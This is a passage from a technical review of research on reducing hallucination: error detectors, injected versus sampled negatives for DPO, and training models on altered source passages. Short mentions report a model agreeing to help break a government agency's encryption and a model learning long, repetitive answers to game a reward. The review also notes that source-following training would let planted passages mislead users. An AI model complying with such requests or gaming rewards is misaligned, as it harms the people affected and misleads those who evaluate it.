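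The other method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarizes part of each document in one sentence. The procedure then deletes sentences from that part one at a time and checks which facts in the summary are still supported. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset.

The resulting detector has 770 million parameters. It averaged 74.7 percent accuracy on ten human-labelled datasets, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4 and 70.4 for AlignScore, which was trained on 4.7 million examples. Nearly all of the datasets consist of model-written text, and none contain deliberately added errors.

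Without the synthetic examples, the same detector scored 59.9, but part of that drop came from a badly placed cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported". When the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each dataset, the detector scored 75.1 with the synthetic examples and 69.1 without them. This gain of about 6 points is a fairer estimate of how much the examples helped.

A human check of 80 examples found that about a fifth had the wrong label. The researchers also trained a detector on summary sentences with injected errors, and it did worse than guessing on the examples built from sentence pairs. That comparison favors their method because they tested on their own synthetic data. The result suggests that the detector did not learn to combine sentences from injected errors, but it does not show how the detector would do on real summaries.

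In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector with 8 billion parameters on these examples, ANLI and other synthetic data. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 judge each example and explain its verdict, and discarded the example if the verdict disagreed with the existing label. They also kept an example only if its explanation made the correct label more likely and the example helped with a varied set of other cases. These filters reduced 52,000 examples to 28,000. Further training rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right answer.

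The detector averaged 86.4 on 12 tasks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 86.1 and ahead of a larger version of MiniCheck at 80.7. Without the filtering, it scored 81.2. Removing only the check on labels lowered the score to 83.5, so accurate labels accounted for only part of the filtering's benefit.

These successes vary with the kind of text. In tests by Huang and Lane, MiniCheck scored 0.875 out of 1 on summaries from older systems but only 0.378 on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten large language models. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 0.885 to 0.493. The two sets differ in how often errors occur, which also affects the score, but FaithBench was difficult even for the best detector.

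Human-labelled training data had a similar weakness. A detector trained on RAGTruth's annotations scored 0.845 on RAGTruth's test summaries and 0.349 on FaithBench. Even real errors may not make good training data if they come from different models than the test errors or were labelled under different rules.

### From detectors to summarizers

Goyal and Durrett tested whether a better detector could improve a summarizer. They used the detector trained on human labels to find unsupported words in XSum references, then left those words out of the loss when they trained BART further. In a human evaluation of summaries of 50 articles, the average share of annotators who judged a summary factual rose from 37.4 to 46.5 percent. This shows that a detector trained on real errors can help a summarizer. However, the method used no negative examples, and they did not repeat the test with a detector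 trained on injected errors.

Realistic errors may matter less for training a summarizer with negative examples than for training an error detector. A detector may miss a kind of error it has never seen. A summarizer also learns from the correct text in each pair, and in Cao and Wang's CNN/DailyMail experiment, even summaries of unrelated articles worked well as negatives.

MiniCheck's results are also hard to apply directly to preference training. Ordinary DPO needs a false text to reject, but MiniCheck's method pairs one claim with two documents and does not produce false texts.

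## Which work better as negatives, injected or sampled errors?

Neither kind of error has a clear advantage yet. The closest thing to a controlled test on factual text found that a model's own likely mistakes made better negatives than popular wrong answers, but the answers were only a few words long. Studies of longer answers varied several things at once. The more careful comparisons come from work on audio and images.

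### What each source offers

| | Injected errors | Sampled errors |
|---|---|---|
| Label certainty | The editor knows what changed, though the new text may still be true. | The label depends on a checker, which can miss errors or reject true claims. |
| Cost | One edit per negative | Several answers per prompt, with every claim checked |
| Rare errors | An editor can write as many as needed. | They appear only as often as the model makes them. |
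| Probability under the trained model | Often low | High, unless the model has changed since it wrote them |
| Style and length | The negative may carry traces of the editor. | One model writes both texts, but they can differ in length and content. |

Rare errors become harder to collect as models improve. If 7 percent of a model's answers contain an error, collecting 1,000 false answers takes about 14,000 samples. A particular kind of error, such as a missing "not" in a drug warning, might hardly ever appear. An editor could create 1,000 examples by removing the "not" from 1,000 correct warnings, but a model that almost never makes this error would learn little from rejecting them.

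### Injected errors in general answers

For their method, F-DPO, Chaduvula and colleagues started with Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 response pairs in which people or models had marked the better response. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as factual or hallucinated. A language model then rewrote correct answers to include two or three plausible errors.

After merging and balancing, the F-DPO data contained 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 the chosen answer was factual and the rejected one was not, in 15,000 both were factual, and in 10,000 neither was. If a pair favored a hallucinated answer over a factual one, a step called label flipping swapped the two. The 20,000 pairs mix rewritten answers with false answers already in Skywork, and the published breakdown does not separate them, so F-DPO is not a pure test of injection.

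For those 20,000 pairs, F-DPO also subtracts a constant λ (100 in the main experiments) from the margin *m*, so the weight on the gradient becomes σ(−β(*m* − λ)). Chaduvula and colleagues do not list β among their training settings, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.1, which is common.

| λ | Weight at a margin of 0 | At 20 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
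| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With λ at 100, the weight stays near 1 until the margin approaches 100. By then, the likelihood ratio of the factual answer to the false one would have grown about 10⁴³-fold from its starting value. So the model keeps training on pairs that ordinary DPO would have almost stopped using. With β at 0.01, the effect would be milder, and the weight would start at 0.73.

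The constant also raises these pairs' share of the total training weight, which at the start of training is 44 percent under ordinary DPO and 62 percent under F-DPO. Counting each pair twice would have the same effect at that point, so it would be a useful control.

The table shows the percentage of answers to held-out Skywork prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Chaduvula and colleagues call this the hallucination rate.

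| Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO with flipped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.2 | 40.0 | not reported | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 9.8 | 14.2 | not reported | 11.6 |

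F-DPO lowered the rate for six of the seven models and raised it for the smallest Gemma. Ordinary DPO with flipped labels is the closest method here to plain preference training on injected errors. It helped two of the Qwen models but left the other three within a percentage point of where they started. Most of F-DPO's advantage on the Qwen and Llama models therefore came from the added constant. Chaduvula and colleagues did not test a version without the rewritten answers, so we cannot tell how much the injected errors contributed.

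GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. The labelling prompt told it to count any vague or incomplete answer as hallucinated, while the scoring prompt described it as "NOT a harsh critic". Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of answers, but they did not measure only factual accuracy. In one example, a model agreed to help break a government agency's encryption, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answer 1 for factuality because it promoted illegal and unethical actions. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing harmful requests.

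Qwen3's large gain also did not carry over to AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts, where F-DPO raised the hallucination rate from only 1.7 percent in the untrained model to 3.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini had rated 49 percent of the untrained model's answers to the Skywork prompts as inadequate, so many of them may have been incomplete rather than false.

The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test on common misconceptions that is scored without a judge. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose the true answer 58.5 percent of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0 percent before training and 47.2 percent after ordinary DPO.

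### False claims against sampled answers

In *KnowTuning*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared a method that includes injected errors with their own version of FactTune, which ranks sampled answers by their share of correct claims. They used general questions from the Dolly dataset and medical questions from MedQuAD.

To make a negative, GPT-3.5 split a correct answer into atomic claims and changed them into false ones, which were then joined end to end. The chosen text was a fluent rewriting of the true claims. An invented pair about the Harwick pool might look like this:

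- Chosen: "Harwick's swimming pool, which opened in 1974, is to close because of the cost of repairs."
- Rejected: "Harwick has a swimming pool. The pool opened in 1980. The pool is to close because of a fall in visitors."

The rejected answer is false but also choppy and repetitive, so a model can learn to avoid it without learning anything about facts.

The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, and the percentage of claims that were correct. GPT-3.5 judged the claims against a reference answer.

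| Llama 2 model and questions | FactTune: correct | Incorrect | Precision | KnowTuning: correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, general | 11.25 | 1.92 | 85.4 | 14.40 | 2.36 | 85.9 |
| 7 billion, medical | 12.83 | 0.83 | 93.9 | 18.04 | 0.98 | 94.9 |
| 13 billion, general | 12.73 | 2.12 | 85.7 | 15.44 | 2.20 | 87.5 |
| 13 billion, medical | 13.02 | 1.01 | 92.8 | 19.01 | 1.11 | 94.5 |

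KnowTuning's answers contained many more correct claims than FactTune's and slightly more incorrect ones. People comparing the answers also preferred KnowTuning's for factuality more often than FactTune's. However, KnowTuning also used extra training questions about facts that were difficult for the model, as well as pairs whose rejected answers left out claims or put them in a random order, so the comparison tests all of its components together.

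Lyu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model without the false-claim pairs. GPT-4 judged this model's answers less factual than the full method's in 21 percent of cases and more factual in 8.5 percent, so the pairs did improve factuality. GPT-4 also judged the answers less complete in 48.5 percent of cases and more complete in 23 percent. The pairs were meant to teach factuality, but the larger loss of completeness suggests that they also taught the model something about how to write an answer.

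### Likely mistakes against popular answers

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *PretrainRL*. They trained Qwen3 base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, on about 12,500 PopQA questions. The answers are names or short phrases, so the correct and false texts barely differ in style or length.

PretrainRL uses answers that the model gives too often as negatives. For each type of question, such as those asking for a capital city, it finds the model's likely answers with beam search and puts the 20 most frequent in a pool. It then pairs each training question with five wrong answers from the pool for its type. For example, a model asked for the capital of Arno, a former French department in Tuscany, may answer Rome instead of Florence. PretrainRL uses DPO to make "Rome" less likely and adds the ordinary training loss on the correct answer.

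For comparison, Liu and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random from the most popular 10% of answers in the dataset and kept every other setting the same. The table shows accuracy on PopQA.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 |
| DPO with the model's likely mistakes, no added loss | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Correct answers only | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| Correct answers and popular negatives | 24.8 | 35.5 |
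| Correct answers and the model's likely mistakes | 37.7 | 48.6 |

Training with popular negatives worked worse than training without negatives, while training with the model's likely mistakes added 8 to 10 points to the gain from correct answers. This fits the earlier calculation that a model gains more from rejecting a false answer it might give.

The injected and sampled errors may differ in more than probability. Liu and colleagues grouped the model's mistakes by question type but describe drawing the popular answers from a single pool. A question about a composer could therefore have been paired with a city, which the model could reject just because it is the wrong type of answer. A popular composer would have been a fairer negative. The untrained model's scores listed with this comparison come from a different dataset, EntityQuestions, so the table above uses those from the main results.

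Training used every PopQA question left after deduplication, so the scores measure how well the models learned those facts, not whether they became more accurate about others.

### Synthetic mistakes in audio reasoning

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared injected and sampled errors directly in *Long Listening Thoughts*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, to reason in writing about a recording before answering a question about it.

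The sampled negatives were reasoning traces in which this model had reached a wrong answer. A larger text model wrote the synthetic ones from the correct reasoning and a detailed description of the recording, keeping the same length and format but introducing a misheard or misread detail that led the reasoning astray. Human annotators judged 77 percent of these mistakes plausible, though they often disagreed.

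The table shows accuracy on three tests of audio understanding. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model learned to write each wrong trace and the correction that followed it. In the DPO experiment, the wrong traces served as rejected texts.

| Training | Source of wrong traces | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Sampled | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Synthetic | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
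| DPO | Sampled | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| DPO | Synthetic | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that synthetic traces generally work better. With DPO, however, the lead is at most 0.3 points, which is close to a tie.

One advantage of the synthetic traces was their number. From 50,000 questions, Kim and colleagues obtained 31,400 usable corrected traces that began with a synthetic mistake, but only 4,100 that began with a sampled one. A second round of sampling produced 4,300 more, of which 1,800 covered questions they already had.

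They also measured how likely each kind of wrong trace was under the model. They report the average negative log-probability per token, and the table also shows this as a typical probability per token.

| Wrong traces | Before fine-tuning | When DPO began |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.767 (46%) | 1.615 (20%) |
| Synthetic | 2.510 (8%) | 1.948 (14%) |

The original model assigned a much higher probability to its own mistakes than to the synthetic ones. Fine-tuning then trained it to reason in a different format, which the synthetic traces shared, and most of the gap disappeared before DPO began. By that point the sampled traces were no longer really on-policy, because an earlier version of the model had generated them.

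The synthetic traces were also easier to tell from the correct ones. The gap in negative log-probability between correct and wrong short traces was 1.233 for synthetic mistakes and 0.900 for sampled ones. Kim and colleagues caution that this difference alone does not explain the results.

### The case for on-policy data in image description

Research on models that describe images instead favors sampled errors. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that injected errors do not come from the model. If a model tends to add a fork to every picture of a dinner table, training it to reject an invented vase may leave the fork as likely as before.

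However, their formal argument concerns the chosen text. The objective behind DPO penalizes moving away from the reference model by the KL divergence, which sums π(*y*) log [π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*)] over all possible texts. If the reference model gives a text zero probability, any positive probability under the trained model makes the sum infinite, so the trained model can never learn to write that text.

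Real language models normally give every text a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite. Raising a text's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 percent adds only about 0.95 to the divergence. But the argument does point to a common problem in comparisons. In pairs with injected errors, people or other models often wrote the correct text too. A researcher who replaces these pairs with sampled ones changes both the chosen and the rejected text, and either change could explain the result.

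*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) lists results for several published methods applied to the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. On AMBER, which asks for image descriptions, 36.8 percent of the original model's responses contained a hallucination. Two methods that inject errors, HALVA and POVID, lowered this to 33.3 and 28.7 percent, while RLAIF-V, which samples both texts from the model, lowered it to 15.8 percent. But on HallusionBench, which asks questions about images, HALVA had the highest accuracy of all the methods, at 48.8 percent, while RLAIF-V reduced accuracy from the original model's 46.8 percent to 35.1 percent. The methods also used different amounts and kinds of data.

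Nam and Jeong's own experiment is better controlled. They gave LLaVA an image and a list of objects in it, had it write several descriptions, and used a judge to pick the best and worst as a training pair. They then repeated this with three other models writing the descriptions. LLaVA's average on five hallucination measures fell from 25.2 to 3.7 after it trained on its own descriptions. It fell only to between 11.2 and 16.0 with the other models' descriptions, even though one of those models had 72 billion parameters.

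This is good evidence for on-policy text, but the experiment does not compare sampled errors with injected ones, because the other models' descriptions were sampled too. The audio and image studies also don't test factual text, because they measure how well a model interprets a recording or a picture. Training may affect that skill differently than it affects a model's accuracy on facts it recalls from memory or reads in a document.

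### How both results could hold

The audio and image results conflict less than they seem to. In the audio study, fine-tuning before DPO made the synthetic traces more likely and the sampled ones less likely. The two sources had therefore become similar in how likely the model was to produce them, which Yang and colleagues consider crucial. Nam and Jeong's method has no such fine-tuning step, so the other models' descriptions probably remained unlike LLaVA's own.

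The supply of errors also differed. A model can describe any image repeatedly, and the judge only has to find one description better than another. In the audio study, a sampled trace was usable only if the model got the answer wrong and explained its reasoning. When sampling yields few negatives, the wider coverage of synthetic errors may make up for their lower probability.

The tests may also measure different skills. A description test counts the mistakes a model makes when it writes freely, so making its habitual mistakes less likely should directly improve its score. Questions about recordings require the model to distinguish between many possible interpretations, and varied synthetic mistakes could help with that even if the model would rarely make them itself. No one has tested these explanations separately.

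### Combining the two

Some methods use the model's own mistakes as negatives and an editor to correct them. Yang and colleagues have the model describe an image, then have GPT-4V correct any errors with as few changes as possible. The original description becomes the rejected text and the corrected one a chosen text. Before DPO, they fine-tune the model on the corrected descriptions and on reference answers, so that the chosen texts are no longer unlikely under the model. With 4,800 training examples, this lowered LLaVA's AMBER hallucination rate to 13.7 percent, slightly lower than RLAIF-V's.

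The same approach could work for summaries and long answers. The rejected text would contain a real mistake, and the chosen text would be almost identical. But the edits would now be in the chosen text, so the model might learn to prefer the editor's wording.

Another option is to inject errors to which the model assigns high probability. An editor could propose ten false versions of a claim, and the trainer could keep the most probable one. The label would be as certain as for any other injected error, and measuring the probabilities takes far less work than checking a long answer claim by claim. Adams and colleagues' results with hard negatives in contrastive training suggest that this could help, although they chose among finished negatives and did not use DPO.

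A training set could also use sampled errors for common mistakes and injected errors for rare but serious ones, such as a wrong dose.

### A fair comparison for long answers

A decisive experiment would use the same prompts and chosen texts in every condition and vary only the false claims. Suppose a model writes a history of the Harwick pool whose only error is giving the opening year as 1968 instead of 1974. Correcting the year produces a chosen text that every condition can share.

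| Condition | Year in the rejected text | Where the year comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1968 | The model's own answer |
| Injected | 1991 | An editor that has not seen the model's answer |
| Matched injection | 1972 | An editor's suggestion that the model finds about as likely as 1968 |
| No negative | None | Fine-tuning on the chosen text only |

If sampled errors and matched injections work equally well, and both beat ordinary injections, probability explains the advantage of sampled errors. If sampled errors still do better than matched injections, something else about the model's own mistakes must matter. The last condition measures how much of the gain comes from the correct text.

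Wrong dates are only the simplest errors, so the experiment would also need wrong relations, unsupported inferences and dropped qualifiers, in the same proportions in each condition. The rejected texts should have the same number of errors and similar lengths. An editor has changed every text except the sampled negative, so the same editor should lightly reword the sentence with the error, or its correct version, in every text. This would keep the editor's style from revealing which text is correct.

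The sampled answers should come from the exact model version that DPO starts from, to avoid the problem in the audio study. Researchers should choose β and the learning rate separately for each condition, because a setting that suits one kind of pair may work poorly for another. They should also run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of pairs and once with equal budgets, because sampled errors might work better when the numbers are equal but worse when the same money buys several times as many injected errors.

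The evaluation should use a different fact-checker from the one that labelled the training data, and people who don't know which model wrote each answer should check a sample. The results should include the numbers of correct and incorrect claims on new topics, as well as precision. Researchers would need about 3,200 independent answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8 percent in the share of answers with a serious error, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

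## Can altered source passages teach a model to follow its sources?

Altered passages can teach a model to give the answer in its source even when it has memorized a different one. Most of the evidence comes from short answers, though, and the training also makes models repeat false information from passages.

Suppose we ask a model whom the United States fought in the First World War and give it a passage that names Germany. If the model answers "Germany", it may have used the passage, or it may have ignored it and relied on knowledge stored in its parameters. Because the answer is the same either way, testing on true passages cannot distinguish the two behaviors, and training on such passages rewards both equally.

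If we replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, a model that follows it should answer "Taiwan", while one that relies on memory will still answer "Germany". The altered passage is called a counterfactual context. The entity swaps described earlier put an error into the response, but this one changes the source, so a faithful response must match the new source. Researchers also use altered sources to test finished models, but here the model trains on them.

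### Swapping the answer in the passage

The Taiwan example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues' *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset.

They trained T5, a text-generating model, on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with Wikipedia passages. They then gave it altered passages for questions it had answered correctly with the original ones. T5 rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and many of its answers matched neither version.

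Their main measure is the memorization ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. If a model gives the original answer, "Germany", 20 times, the substitute, "Taiwan", 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29 percent. The 30 other answers don't count, so a model that often gives neither answer can still have a low ratio. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may also mean the model never learned the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' selection of questions does not rule this out, because T5 could have taken the original answers from the original passages.

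On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This is presumably because larger models remember more answers.

To reduce this reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, about one for every four original examples. They trained the model on the correct answers in the ordinary way, without negative examples. The table shows the effect on the memorization ratio and on exact-match accuracy with unaltered passages, both in percent.

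| Questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy on true passages |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New, with unseen answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| About news articles (NewsQA) | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

Accuracy fell only on the training questions, where recalling the answer had been useful. It rose most on questions with unseen answers, which T5 had to find in the passage. This is good evidence that training on false passages can teach a model to take its answers from the passage, and that this skill helps when the passage is true.

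The swaps are imperfect. People looking for the answer in a sample of altered passages picked the substituted one 82 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for answers in original passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) makes the swaps more realistic by taking substitutes from datasets that list alternative answers to the same question.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies entity substitution on a much larger scale. Its program produced 99,094 altered examples from 174,640 questions in two existing datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Most of the rejected questions had answers that the name recognizer did not find, such as descriptive phrases, so a model can learn little from the dataset about relations or reasons. All 200 audited examples passed four automatic checks, but these tested only whether the program had made the replacement and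 kept the passage to a reasonable length.

The published examples include errors that such checks miss. One passage gives the birthplace of the actor David Soul as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. Another is supposed to name Sri Lanka as the country whose currency is the rufiyaa, but the printed excerpt still names the Maldives, which may be a mistake in the table. Ju and colleagues did not train or test any model on the dataset, so its value for training is unknown. They say that an AI agent did the research and drafted the paper, while people supervised and checked the work.

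### When the rejected answer is true

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses altered passages to make preference pairs. One of its questions is "Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship?" Moore was an English footballer, so a model that relies on memory should answer Charles III, the British head of state.

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Altered passage | Bobby Moore is American, and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. |
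| Chosen answer | Željko Komšić |
| Rejected answer | Charles III |

The rejected answer, Charles III, is correct in the real world and is rejected only because the passage does not support it. The chosen answer is factually false. Factuality training usually does the reverse, putting the false claim in the rejected answer. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, so what the model learns depends on which answers the trainer marks as chosen and rejected.

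Both answers include their reasoning, written with the same sentence templates, so they are hard to tell apart by style. In the chosen answer, the altered facts lead to Komšić, while in the rejected answer, the true facts lead to Charles III.

The question comes from ConFiQA, a benchmark that Bi and colleagues built from facts about popular Wikipedia subjects, which models are likely to remember. It has three tasks with 6,000 questions each. The simplest asks about one altered fact. The other two require combining two to four facts, with one fact altered in one task and all of them in the other. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model gave the passage's answer before and after Context-DPO.

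| Model | One fact | Several facts, one altered | Several facts, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

These gains are large, but the reported improvements of 35 to 280 percent are relative, which makes them seem even larger. Qwen2's 280 percent is an average that includes the rise from 10.0 to 54.9 as a 449 percent increase.

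The training pairs came from ConFiQA too, so tests on other data are more informative. With altered passages for Natural Questions, Llama 3 gave the substituted answer 98.4 percent of the time after training, up from 60.7 percent. On questions from another dataset, MQuAKE, the models also got better at following instructions to treat a fact as changed.

It is less clear that the rejected answers caused the gains. When Bi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers alone, ConFiQA scores rose by at most 2.1 points. But *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller difference between ordinary fine-tuning and Context-DPO. On ConFiQA, Llama 3 scored 58.2 percent as released, 70.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.9 after Context-DPO. The two studies measured accuracy differently, and the fine-tuned models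 may have learned from different data. Still, the second comparison suggests that fine-tuning on well-chosen answers can produce most of the gain from training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

A prompt can also make a model follow its sources more closely. When the prompt told Llama 2 to answer from the passage and presented the passage as someone's opinion, the model scored 52.0 and 50.7 on the two harder tasks, within about two points of Context-DPO. The other three models scored much higher with Context-DPO than with the prompt.

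### When the documents do not contain the answer

A search engine often returns documents that do not answer the question. A model trained to always take its answer from the documents may then pick whatever name it finds there. *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains models to avoid both this mistake and the opposite mistake of ignoring a document that contains the answer.

Their example asks who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election. The model remembers Joe Biden.

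| Documents | Chosen | Rejected | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris has become the presumed nominee, and Mark Kelly may be her running mate. | Harris | Biden | Ignoring the document |
| The same | Harris | Kelly | Taking the wrong name from it |
| Hubert Humphrey became the nominee in 1968. | Biden | Humphrey | Trusting an irrelevant document |

Context-DPO teaches the model to reject only the remembered answer. The pair with Kelly addresses this weakness because Kelly appears in the document, so the model has to work out which person is the nominee.

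In the pair with Humphrey, the chosen answer is whatever the model said without documents, whether or not it was right. Here it said "Biden", which was out of date once Harris was the presumed nominee. The pair therefore teaches the model to disregard an irrelevant document, but does not teach it the right answer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the desired answers, then trained them with DPO. Each test prompt contained four documents. "Follows the document" is the share of answers that matched the relevant document when the prompt included one. "Keeps its own answer" is the share that matched the model's remembered answer when all four documents were irrelevant.

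| Model | Measure | Released | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2, 7 billion | Follows the document | 43.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 |
| Baichuan2, 7 billion | Keeps its own answer | 9.8 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Follows the document | 52.7 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Keeps its own answer | 12.0 | 42.9 | 44.6 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The pairs helped Baichuan2 follow relevant documents but barely helped Llama 2. The full method also raised both scores on two other question sets and on medical questions. The models still usually failed to keep their own answers when the documents were irrelevant.

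The pairs also had to be balanced. In an early version, answers from memory were longer than answers from the documents, and DPO taught the models to prefer longer answers. Without a correction, Baichuan2 followed the relevant document only 54.5 percent of the time. The ratio of the two main kinds of pair mattered too. More pairs about ignored documents made the model follow relevant documents more often but also made it easier to distract with irrelevant ones, and more pairs about irrelevant documents did the reverse.

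### Rewards instead of pairs

Altered passages suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether a response contains the substituted answer. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a model earns a reward if its response contains the substituted answer and not the original one. It receives a penalty if the original appears, even alongside the substitute, or if neither does. Two other terms discourage it from drifting far from the starting model or repeating itself.

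The researchers trained three models with about 7 billion parameters on original and altered passages from Natural Questions. They tested only on questions that a model could answer without a passage, to ensure it knew the original answer. The chat version of Llama 2 gave the substituted answer 94.9 percent of the time, up from 46.0 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.4 percent, but the model then answered with bare names instead of full sentences.

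Results on whether the training generalizes are mixed, although Zhang, Shi and colleagues claim that it generalizes well. They tested it on ConflictQA, a multiple-choice dataset in which GPT-4 wrote more coherent false evidence. The trained models were more accurate than the released models given the same kind of instruction in three of six cases, and less accurate in the other three. Two models have identical scores on one part of the test, so the published table may contain an error.

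Si, Zhao and colleagues' method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning with more varied passages. From facts in Wikidata, a public database, GPT-4o writes 10,000 training questions with four kinds of context:

- a passage that states the answer directly
- a passage that requires combining up to four facts
- up to three passages about different facts, in random order
- a passage with a false answer in place of the true one

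The model reasons in writing, then gives a long answer followed by a short one. It earns one point if the short answer is correct for the passage and one for using the right format. To reward the long answer, the procedure replaces the passage with that answer and asks the question again. The model earns another point if it can still find the correct short answer.

Si, Zhao and colleagues used CANOE to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3. They report that it raised Llama 3's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6 percent and that a trained 7-billion-parameter model did better overall than GPT-4o. The tasks included ConFiQA, questions with retrieved documents, summaries and other long texts. CANOE doesn't need human labels, but it still depends on a strong model because GPT-4o wrote the training passages.

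CTRL-RAG, by Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), removes a document instead of altering one. The model writes an answer *y*, and the training program computes the answer's log-probability given all the documents, *D*. It then repeats the calculation with each supporting document left out in turn and keeps the largest drop:

> E = log P(y | D) − min over d of log P(y | D without d)

If E exceeds a set threshold, the reward is E ÷ √T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

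Suppose a nine-token answer about who proposed closing the Harwick pool has a log-probability of −3 with the news passage and −15 without it. E is 12, and the reward is 12 ÷ 3, or 4. If the question were about the capital of France, removing a document might lower the log-probability only from −1 to −1.5, because the model can answer without it. E would be 0.5, probably below the threshold. The reward therefore favors answers that the model could not easily have given from memory.

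Dividing by √T was a compromise. The model learned to write long, repetitive answers when there was no adjustment for length, but dividing by T hindered learning.

Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining information from multiple documents. They tested the models on held-out questions from the same datasets, on four other question sets, and on PRGB, which uses placeholders to keep models from relying on what they learned in training. On PRGB, the new reward scored between 0 and 3.6 points higher than a reward for correct answers, depending on the model and on whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Multiplying the two rewards did better than the correctness reward alone in all four settings, by 1.0 to 3.0 points.

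### The cost of obeying a false document

The main objection to this training is that a model rewarded for repeating planted answers will also repeat mistakes, outdated facts and deliberate misinformation. On ConFiQA questions about one altered fact, Context-DPO nearly doubled how often Llama 3 gave the passage's false answer, to 69.7 percent, while true answers fell from 44.3 to 12.7 percent. The benchmark counts this as success, but the same change would help someone who had planted the passage to mislead users.

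A model that has not been trained to follow altered passages can still ignore some alterations. Longpre and colleagues tested nonsensical swaps, such as replacing a date with a person's name. When they replaced a number or date with text on familiar questions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time. They do not report whether training on altered passages made T5 less likely to keep the original answer after such swaps.

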